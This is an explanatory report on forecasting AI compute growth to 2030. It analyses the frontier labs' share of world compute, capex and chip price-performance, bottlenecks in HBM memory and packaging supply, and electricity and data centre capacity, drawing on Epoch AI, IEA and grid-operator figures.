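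This is a good argument against expecting an early stop, but a weaker one that growth will stay at four- to fivefold. *AI in 2030* examines each input separately and finds that none clearly rules out the trend, but the trend can continue only if all of them are sufficient at the same time. The paper mentions the gap between the growth of training runs and the growth of the chip stock only in a footnote.

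### Growing into a limited share of world compute

Writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, Josh You centred his argument on a similar gap. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total, but only until they have nearly all of it.

In his example, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. After n years their share is:

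share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^n

The share doubles in about two and a half years, rising from 20% to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and then about 84% in the fifth year. In that year, everyone else's combined compute would grow by only 28%, while the world's stock would triple.

Other users would resist this long before the end. Google and Meta use many of their chips for the very profitable work of choosing which posts and advertisements people see. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business. Much of the rest of the market is under long-term contracts, so a lab that wants those chips may have to pay the current user to give them up. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

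The limit comes sooner if we count all the leading labs. The five in the table had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million probably in operation. At the growth rates in Josh You's example, they would need every AI chip in the world after about 2.5 to 3.5 years.

A lab can grow without reducing the compute available outside the five labs if it rents from another lab in the group. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. This increased Anthropic's compute and reduced what SpaceXAI could use, but left the five labs' combined share unchanged. Such deals can let individual companies keep growing very fast after the group's growth has slowed.

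### Why 70% more spending tripled the stock

Once the labs can no longer increase their share, the growth of their compute depends on the world's supply of new chips, and thus on capex. Hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% in 2025, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2, but the world's stock of compute roughly tripled.

Much of the difference arises because 2.2 is the expected growth factor for the compute bought each year, while the tripling refers to the total stock. If the stock was 100 units at the end of 2024, it needed 200 more in 2025 to triple. According to Epoch AI, new compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, so the industry must have added about 74 units in 2024. Had additions grown only 2.2-fold, they would have been about 164 units in 2025, bringing the stock to about 264. The expected growth of the stock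 was therefore 2.6-fold. This exceeds 2.2-fold because the industry had so few chips before the boom that each year's purchases were large compared with what it already owned.

The remaining gap is between the expected 2.2-fold growth in purchases and the actual 2.7-fold growth. Each dollar of capex seems to have bought about 60% more compute than in 2024, rather than the expected 30%. That 30% is a long-run average, and much of what the industry bought in 2025 belonged to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Capex also pays for buildings and for equipment unrelated to AI, so spending on AI chips can grow faster than the total. Buyers moved towards cheaper chips too. Google's stock of its own TPU chips quadrupled in 2025, from about 0.9 million to 3.7 million H100e. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPUs cost 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia chips of similar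 speed.

The stock of computing power can't keep tripling every year if spending grows 70% a year, unless price-performance improves faster than its historical average. If the amount added each year grows 2.2-fold annually from now on, the stock will grow about 2.5-fold in 2026, 2.3-fold in 2027, and about 2.2-fold a year after that.

### What fourfold growth would cost

Suppose the labs have run out of room to expand their share and still want to quadruple their compute every year. The world's stock then has to quadruple too. A stock that goes from 1 to 4 to 16 units needs additions of 3 and then 12, so purchases of compute must also quadruple every year. The required growth in capex is:

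capex growth = 4 ÷ price-performance growth

Capex has to grow 3.1-fold a year if compute per dollar improves at its historical rate of 1.3-fold a year. It would still have to grow 2.5-fold a year if compute per dollar improved as much every year as it did in 2025.

Hyperscaler capex has followed its recent trend closely. It was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion in February. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends this trend to $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, fourfold growth in compute would require $2.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $6 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. Josh You concludes that spending could rise this fast only if AI had already begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

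He does not predict that progress will stop, since the stock of chips grows even when capex is flat, and companies can keep improving their models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Plans and growth in 2026

OpenAI's plans suggest another year of very fast growth, followed by a slowdown. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that its compute spending would roughly triple in 2026, to $50 billion. If each dollar buys 30% more compute than a year earlier, OpenAI's compute will grow fourfold, as usual. However, hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If OpenAI had to pay the higher prices on everything it rents, its compute would grow only about 2.4-fold. The real effect should be smaller, since OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts.

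Outside forecasts put OpenAI's power capacity at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 GW a year earlier. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity would grow about 2.2-fold in 2027, after roughly tripling every year since 2023. With more efficient chips, its computing power in H100 equivalents might still triple, which is no faster than the world's stock of computing power grew in 2025.

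Anthropic has been growing faster. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and planned to spend about $6 billion in the second, close to its total for all of 2025.

Growth in the world's supply seems to have slowed a little. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between generations of chips, and Nvidia's sales figures did not yet include its new Rubin chips. Other suppliers were speeding up. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of all the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025.

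Total capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold over the year, a little less than the tripling in Josh You's example. If that pace continues and the labs still quadruple their compute each year, a 20% share of the total doubles in about 19 months instead of 29 and reaches 100% in less than four years.

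## Forecasting the supply of AI chips

The number of chips that factories can make limits how fast the world's stock of AI compute can grow. The main parts of an AI chip are processors, fast memory, and the package that connects them. Only a few companies make each part, and whichever part is scarcest limits the number of finished chips. Since 2025 the scarcest part has been memory. Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from 2027 to beyond 2030. Memory has become so expensive that companies' spending on data centres is now growing faster than the compute they get for it.

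### The three parts

Logic dies do the calculations. A die is a small rectangle of silicon. Manufacturers print dozens of them on a round wafer about 30 centimetres across, then cut it up. Taiwan's TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic wafers. Most of those wafers are used for phones, PCs and other products, not AI chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic dies and feeds them data quickly. It consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can produce it at commercial scale, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*.

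TSMC joins an AI chip's logic and memory using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC uses it because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Because TSMC both makes the logic and does the packaging, a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of AI chips.

### From chip sales to parts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component went to the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2024 and 2025. The model works backwards from the number of chips each company sold.

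A chip sold in April contains parts from earlier in the year. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before the sale and starts packaging about eight weeks before it. It therefore assigns 77% of the logic, and two-thirds of the packaging and HBM, to the quarter before the sale. It also counts chips that used parts but brought in no revenue, such as the roughly 700,000 unsold H200 chips that Nvidia reportedly had at the end of 2025.

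Three formulas then convert chips into parts:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the fraction of products that work. It is typically 50% to 85% for advanced logic dies and 95% to 99% for the more mature version of CoWoS. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it.

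Epoch AI compares these amounts with its own estimates of total supply. For 3-nanometre wafers, it starts with TSMC's revenue from them, about $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives about 445,000 worldwide. For packaging, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures for TSMC's capacity. For HBM, it divides one manufacturer's sales by that manufacturer's market share, then checks the results against annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

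Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The results are close to other analysts' estimates. JP Morgan calculated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. The estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, with JP Morgan at 96,000 and Epoch AI at 81,000, perhaps because JP Morgan's figure includes chips that Google's supplier Broadcom made for other customers.

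### How the scarcest part sets output

To forecast chip production, we can reverse the calculation and work from the supply of parts to the number of chips. Suppose a chip needs two logic dies and 200 GB of HBM. A logic wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70% work, and a packaging wafer holds 16 packages, of which 95% work. The quantities below are invented.

| Part | Supply in one quarter | Chips this would allow |
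|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60,000 wafers | 60,000 × 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.95 = 1,197,000 |
| Packaging | 70,000 wafers | 70,000 × 16 × 0.95 = 1,064,000 |
| HBM | 160 million GB | 160,000,000 ÷ 200 × 0.95 = 760,000 |

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits the industry to 760,000 chips, so extra logic or packaging wouldn't raise output. With 40% more HBM, the industry could make 1,064,000 chips, but packaging would then become the limit. Doubling the supply of HBM would therefore raise output by only 40%.

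Designers can also respond to a shortage by using less of the scarce part. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, Nvidia was reportedly considering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less HBM, so the same supply of DRAM could be enough for 50% more chips. Counting those chips in H100 equivalents would overstate the benefit, because that measure ignores memory.

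### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

The scarcest part changed during the two years that Epoch AI's model covers. These are the shares of world supply that the four designers used:

| Part | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging capacity was almost fully used in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, demand for HBM rose sharply because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100. Chinese companies, which had stockpiled HBM in late 2024, bought far less once US export controls took effect.

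Epoch AI bases its estimate of HBM supply on sales, so the 97% figure means that nearly all the HBM sold went to these four designers. That could be true even if the factories could have made more, so it doesn't prove that HBM was scarce. Better evidence of scarcity is that all three manufacturers had effectively sold out, and that large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the circuits.

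Logic was a less strict limit, because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025 and could get more by outbidding makers of other products. They could afford this because logic was about 13% of their component costs in 2025, so paying 50% more for every wafer would have raised those costs by only about 7%. Outbidding them may not work for much longer, because Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Omdia reports that customers have already reserved most of TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre capacity.

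Spending on components more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the total rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all its cost estimates were wrong in the direction that lowers memory's share, the latest figure would still be 54%.

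### Forecasting new capacity

Analysts expect TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. If we take the midpoints and assume steady expansion within each year, average capacity doubled in 2025 and will grow about 1.6-fold in 2026. New AI compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so each packaging wafer carried about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. The same improvement per wafer in 2026 would allow new compute to roughly double, close to the 2.2-fold growth implied by trends in spending and price-performance.

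That forecast assumes there will be enough HBM. The National's *AI has developed a memory problem* (2026) gives an estimate of $77 billion in HBM sales for 2026, 2.2 times Epoch AI's total for 2025. Some of the increase may come from higher prices, so the quantity of memory has probably grown by less.

Orders for manufacturing equipment show how much capacity chipmakers could add, because a factory can't produce more than its machines allow. Omdia reports that equipment suppliers, including Tokyo Electron and the lithography machine maker ASML, are struggling to produce enough. Equipment orders are less useful for forecasting the supply of HBM specifically, since a memory company can switch production between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

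*Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand* (Chee, 2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei Asia of memory makers' factory schedules for the next few years. Samsung planned to begin mass production at its fourth Pyeongtaek factory in 2027 or later and to open a fifth in 2028 or later. SK Hynix expected to complete a plant in Yongin in February 2027. The research firm Counterpoint calculated that output had to grow by 12% to end the memory shortage, but the companies planned growth of only 7.5%.

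These numbers imply a much milder shortage than Chee's headline suggests. If production grew by 7.5% when it needed to grow by 12%, manufacturers would still meet about 96% of demand. The 60% is probably the share of the necessary *increase* that the plans would deliver.

Contracts are further evidence, and more credible than a supplier's predictions because customers commit their own money. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes contracts of up to five years in which buyers prepay 25% to 30% of the cost. It also reports that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) cites the company's own, more modest claim that long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

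SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026. That is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone, so it has the money to expand faster. But factories take years to build, and the company has reason to fear building too many. In early 2023, after demand for memory collapsed, its competitor Micron was planning to cut 15% of its workforce.

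### When the memory shortage might end

Memory manufacturers predict the longest shortages. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, has predicted that 2027 will be the worst year ever for supply and that the shortage will last beyond 2030. He made this prediction around the time the company raised about $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States (Knight, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026. A manufacturer that persuades customers the shortage will last can charge more and sign longer contracts.

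Most market researchers expect the shortage to ease sooner than manufacturers do. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026). TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expects DRAM prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027 and to fall from early 2028, or from late 2027 in its pessimistic scenario. Counterpoint predicted in April that supply and demand would return to balance in 2028. Deloitte's forecast is closer to those of the manufacturers. It estimates that new plants may not add much capacity until 2029 or 2030, according to UA.News' *Amazon US memory and storage prices rise by 85–553%*.

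These firms sell research and advice, so they have less obvious reasons to favour one answer, but memory buyers have an interest in predicting an early end to the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that Jason Chen, who runs the computer maker Acer, has accused manufacturers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their profits.

Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that TrendForce and memory manufacturers are partly forecasting different things. TrendForce forecasts the contract price of ordinary DRAM, while manufacturers are talking about all memory, including HBM. Prices can also stop rising while memory remains scarce. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that price growth slowed sharply in late 2026, even though industry sources expected leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50%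 less over the next two or three quarters. One reason for the slowdown is that some long-term contracts cap the price.

The forecasts for 2028 are harder to reconcile, because falling prices don't fit with a market much tighter than in 2026. TrendForce and the manufacturers agree that new factories take years to build, and TrendForce expects several to open by 2028. They disagree mainly about demand. TrendForce also made its forecast later, in November, after some buyers had begun to reconsider their plans. Micron and SK Hynix made theirs in September and October. Investors seem to have doubts too. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-2026, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

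An early end to the memory shortage would not necessarily mean faster growth in compute. If new factories ended the shortage, AI companies could buy more chips. But it could also end because data centres lacked power or money and demand fell, in which case memory would become cheaper while companies were buying fewer chips.

### Why capex can grow faster than compute

Memory prices have risen so quickly that companies now pay much more for the same equipment. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise by about another 270%. Together these increases would multiply the price by about six. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecasts that sales of memory chips will grow by 248% in 2026. Factory plans imply that output will grow by only 7.5%, so nearly all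 of the increase in sales would have to come from higher prices.

Higher memory prices reduce the number of servers a capex budget can buy. Suppose a server costs $100,000, including $20,000 of memory. If memory triples in price, the server costs $140,000, and a company that increases its budget by 70% can buy only 21% more servers (1.7 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.21). Memory's share of the cost also rises from 20% to 43%, although the server is the same.

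Prices have risen less for AI servers than for some other servers. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* relays a Financial Times report that servers with AI chips had become 20% to 30% more expensive, while memory-heavy servers without them had at least tripled in price. One reason is that processors account for most of an AI server's cost. Another is that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than cloud companies do, according to a SemiAnalysis study described by Digital Today. But HBM prices, which are set in annual contracts, may soon catch up. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that manufacturers were earning more from some ordinary server memory than from HBM, which strengthened their case for raising HBM prices in 2027.

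TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that capex at the major cloud companies will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share will rise from 47% to 68%. If their capex in 2025 was $100, these percentages imply:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capex | $198 | $297 |
| Memory | $93 | $202 |
| Everything else | $105 | $95 |

Total capex rises by half in 2027, but spending on everything except memory falls by 9%. If each non-memory dollar bought 30% more compute than the year before, in line with past improvement, the amount of new compute would grow by only about 18%. Applying the same 30% to total capex would give a forecast of 95% growth.

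The true effect is probably smaller. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) links to a Morgan Stanley forecast that memory will take more than half of global cloud capex in 2027. If the share in the table were 50% instead of 68%, new compute would grow by about 84%. The result depends heavily on this uncertain share, so forecasts of wafers, packages and chips are a better guide to physical growth in 2027 than capex forecasts.

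Dollar figures could instead understate growth in chip purchases once memory gets cheaper. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports that the brokerage GF Securities expects DRAM to fall from $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028. If memory made up 68% of capex and its price halved, the same equipment would cost 34% less. Companies could then cut capex by a quarter and still buy more chips than the year before.

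## Forecasting electricity supply and data centre construction

AI chips need data centres with enough electricity to run them. Forecasters estimate how much power AI will need by counting chips or tracking construction sites, and their forecasts for 2030 differ by more than a factor of two. Evidence from 2026 suggests that memory supply currently limits worldwide AI capacity more than power does, though power shortages delay some data centres and make them more expensive. Many people in the industry regard power as the main limit on AI in the United States.

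### Counting chips

The top-down method starts from chip sales:

facility power = chips sold × rated power per chip × overhead

Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to account for everything else in the facility. A million H100s, rated at 700 watts each, therefore need 0.7 GW, and the whole facility needs 1.75 GW.

For the chips that five large manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, the method gives about 30 GW, roughly the peak electricity demand of New York State. Dividing by 2.5 leaves 12 GW for the chips themselves, or 600 watts for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. This figure should be a little below the H100's 700 watts because newer chips do more computation per watt.

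The overhead factor comes from one type of server, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. A factor of 2 would lower the total from 30 GW to 24 GW. The 30 GW also includes chips that were not yet installed. If only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running, they needed roughly 18 to 24 GW at full speed and less otherwise.

Power capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is easy to confuse with electricity consumption, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt of capacity in full use all year consumes 8.76 TWh, but data centres rarely run at full capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, expects the world's data centres of all kinds to have about 240 GW of capacity in 2030 and to use 1,000 TWh that year. That is an average load of 114 GW, or 48% of capacity, so multiplying capacity by the hours in a year would give about twice the consumption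 the IEA expects.

### Tracking construction sites

The bottom-up method adds up individual data centres. For each site, a forecaster records the planned power and opening date, then looks for evidence of progress. A permit shows how much equipment the developer intends to install, and satellite images show whether building has begun. This invented example forecasts the power available at the end of 2028:

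| Site | Evidence | Planned power | Chance of running in time | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Already running | 0.3 GW | 100% | 0.30 GW |
| B | Buildings and substation going up | 1.0 GW | 90% | 0.90 GW |
| C | Permits and cleared land | 1.5 GW | 50% | 0.75 GW |
| D | Announcement only | 2.0 GW | 10% | 0.20 GW |
| Total | | 4.8 GW | | 2.15 GW |

The plans add up to more than twice the expected power. The chances in the fourth column are the hardest to estimate, because companies have been building gigawatt-scale AI data centres for only a few years.

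Forecasts of data centre capacity can depend largely on unfinished buildings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put the US capacity of OpenAI's Stargate project at over 9 GW by 2029. In April 2026, only 0.3 GW was operating, at Abilene in Texas, though six more sites were under construction.

The IEA combines the two methods. It relies mainly on worldwide server sales, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), and also tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Those sites had about 17 GW of capacity in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, and will have about 50 GW when complete. Their current capacity is well below Epoch AI's total for chips sold, partly because many AI chips are in smaller or older data centres that aren't among the 93.

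Site lists are also incomplete forecasts. Finishing the 93 sites would add 33 GW, but the IEA expects AI servers to account for more than 90 GW of new capacity by 2030. Most of that would have to come from data centres too small for the list or not yet started.

### Forecasts for 2030

EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, wrote *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI. It forecasts the power needed for the largest single training run. RAND, a US research organisation, extrapolated chip supply to forecast the total for all AI data centres, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports RAND's results. The IEA published projections for all data centres in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) and again in *World Energy Outlook 2026* (November 2026).

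| Forecast | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Largest single training run | 4 to 16 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | All AI worldwide | over 100 GW plausible by 2030 |
| RAND, 2025 | All AI worldwide | 68 GW by 2027, up to 327 GW by 2030 |
| IEA, April 2026 | All data centres worldwide | 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025 |
| IEA, November 2026 | All data centres worldwide | 1,000 TWh in 2030 |

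The range for a single training run comes from this relationship:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × growth in run length)

Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by 40% a year, and training runs may get 10% to 20% longer each year. Using the middle of each range, the power demand of the largest runs would grow 2.8-fold a year (4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15)). These runs used a little over 0.1 GW in 2025, so they would use about 17 GW after five years of such growth. At the historical growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, they would use about 5 GW.

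If training runs stopped getting longer, the same compute would need about 34 GW by 2030. Epoch AI acknowledges that a developer might well accept slower growth in compute instead. The forecast also leaves out limits on the power supply and estimates only what developers would need to stay on trend. They could reduce the power needed at any one location by spreading a run over several sites.

The forecasts for AI as a whole disagree much more. If the world's AI compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as recent trends in spending and price-performance imply, and efficiency improves by 40% a year, power grows 1.57-fold a year. It would then rise from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 290 GW at the end of 2030, which is close to RAND's upper figure.

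The IEA expects far slower growth. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, but the IEA projects that it will only triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. With the same gains in efficiency, AI compute would grow about 1.75-fold a year.

The figures differ mainly because the IEA allows for shortages. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that bottlenecks in chip packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption". The IEA's projection for 2030 has hardly changed since April 2025, although investment has risen sharply. A forecaster who treated the IEA's figure as unconstrained demand and then reduced it for a shortage of turbines would count that shortage twice.

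### Why the Texas queue overstates demand

Grid operators get their own evidence of demand from data centres' requests to connect. By June 2026, large users were asking to connect about 438 GW to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), where the record demand is 85.5 GW. Data centres made up almost 90% of this queue, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026).

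Most of these projects will never exist. Until recently, a company could join the queue by filling in an information form, so speculators reserved places before they had money or land. Real developers also apply in several places for a single project and build wherever they can connect soonest. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* describes an earlier stage, when the queue had grown from 63 GW to 233 GW in 14 months. More than half of that power belonged to projects that had not submitted studies for ERCOT to review, and only about 7.5 GW had connected. (This 3% isn't a completion rate, since most of the requests were too new for anyone to have built anything.)

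These requests can badly distort an official forecast. ERCOT's preliminary forecast of April 2026 put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, a figure ERCOT itself says is wrong, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Large projects accounted for more than 250 GW of it, so the forecast would have been below 118 GW without them.

To turn a queue into a forecast, planners have to discount it in three ways:

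expected load = requested power × share left after removing duplicates × chance of completion × share of the connection used

The last factor, the share of the connection used, is included because developers often request a bigger connection than a data centre needs at first and add servers gradually. Suppose a developer requests 1 GW at each of five sites but intends to build only one. If the project has a 60% chance of completion and would use 70% of its connection, the expected load is 5 GW × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 GW, about a twelfth of what the developer requested.

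Texas is now collecting the information needed to estimate these factors under Senate Bill 6, a state law that requires large customers to disclose duplicate requests and pay a $100,000 fee. The disclosure rule should help more than the fee, which is only about 0.0003% of the cost of a 1 GW data centre, using Epoch AI's rough figure of $30 billion. That is too little to deter anyone who thinks a place in the queue might be worth money.

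ERCOT's new procedure has stricter entry conditions. ERCOT will study projects in groups, beginning with a "Batch Zero" of proposals that already have land and financing. KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026) adds that the criteria may include whether a developer has ordered equipment. Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that Texas's governor ordered an audit of every data centre request in August 2026. Projects that don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid.

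National consumption is a useful check on such totals. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that US electricity use will grow by close to 2% in 2026. The country uses a little over 4,000 TWh a year, so this growth would add an average of roughly 9 GW of load across all uses, including air conditioning and industry. A single state's grid is unlikely to add fifty times that much within a few years.

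Speculative requests can still delay real data centres. ERCOT used to study each project separately, and its results went out of date whenever another project nearby joined the queue. KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers* (2026) quotes an ERCOT official who called the repeated studies a "doom loop". According to an industry association, some projects that meet every requirement have waited years.

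### The case that power is the main blocker

Slow grid connections are the strongest evidence that power limits AI. Connecting to the grid takes years in many regions, and planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more than the peak load their grids can now support. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that a renewable power plant or a very large data centre takes one to five years to build, while work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

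Equipment is scarce too. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary on the IEA's April report, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers, which change the supply's voltage, and five years for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are wary of building many new factories in case demand collapses.

These delays are long compared with the life of an AI chip, so several generations of chips could be released and superseded while a data centre waited for a new transmission line.

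### Paying for faster power

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argued that power would probably delay data centres by months, not years. The main reason it gave is that the chips in a leading AI data centre cost about ten times as much as the power, so a company can afford to pay far more than the usual price for electricity if that gets its chips running sooner.

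A company that had spent $10 billion on chips and planned to spend $1 billion on power would do better to pay triple for power than to leave the chips idle for a year while it waited for cheap power. Paying triple would add $2 billion, or 18%, to its total costs. Waiting would lose it a year's revenue and $2.3 billion of the chips' value, since new chips offer about 30% more performance per dollar each year and the same computing speed would then cost only $7.7 billion.

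Epoch AI identifies several sources that companies could pay for:

- Gas turbines: two of the three largest manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to make more than 200 GW in total by 2030. Small turbines derived from jet engines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for large, efficient ones, though in a few examples they cost over 50% more.
- Solar: the United States installed about 40 GW in 2024. Five years at that rate would give 200 GW, enough for perhaps 40 GW of data centres because of nights and cloud.
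- Demand response: data centres reduce their power use when the grid is busiest. Grids have spare capacity most of the time, because their owners build them for the hottest or coldest days.

Demand response could provide the most power for the least construction. According to a study cited by Epoch AI, the US grid could support 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried this at a scale close to 76 GW, and Epoch AI warns that the estimates may be too optimistic.

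Epoch AI expects US AI data centres to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, and it also tests its argument against 100 GW. Its cost argument works better for one company than for the whole industry, because one company can pay to move ahead of other customers in the queue for turbines. This doesn't increase the number of turbines that factories can make this year.

American customers have provided 20% to 40% of the turbine makers' revenue. At those shares, the United States would get 40 to 80 GW of the 200 GW. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity during peak demand, which leaves 32 to 64 GW for all American users. Mitsubishi Heavy and smaller manufacturers would add some capacity. Gas could therefore supply much of what AI needs, but only if data centres outbid most other American buyers or the factories expand further.

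### On-site generation in 2026

Companies' main way to avoid the wait for a grid connection has been to generate electricity at the data centre. Elon Musk's xAI, which did this early, rented gas turbines, ran some before it had permits, and bought a power plant overseas to take apart and ship to the United States.

Plans for power plants to supply data centres have multiplied. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity by spring 2026, of which 5.6 GW was under construction. Portfolio reports that plans for gas plants to supply US data centres had reached about 180 GW by August, but that turbine shortages would delay much of this capacity. The two totals may not cover exactly the same projects.

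Satellite images suggest far less will be ready by 2030. The IEA found in April that only about one-fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas to provide 15 to 27 GW for data centres by 2030, between a twelfth and a seventh of the capacity planned in August. Most of this would be in the United States.

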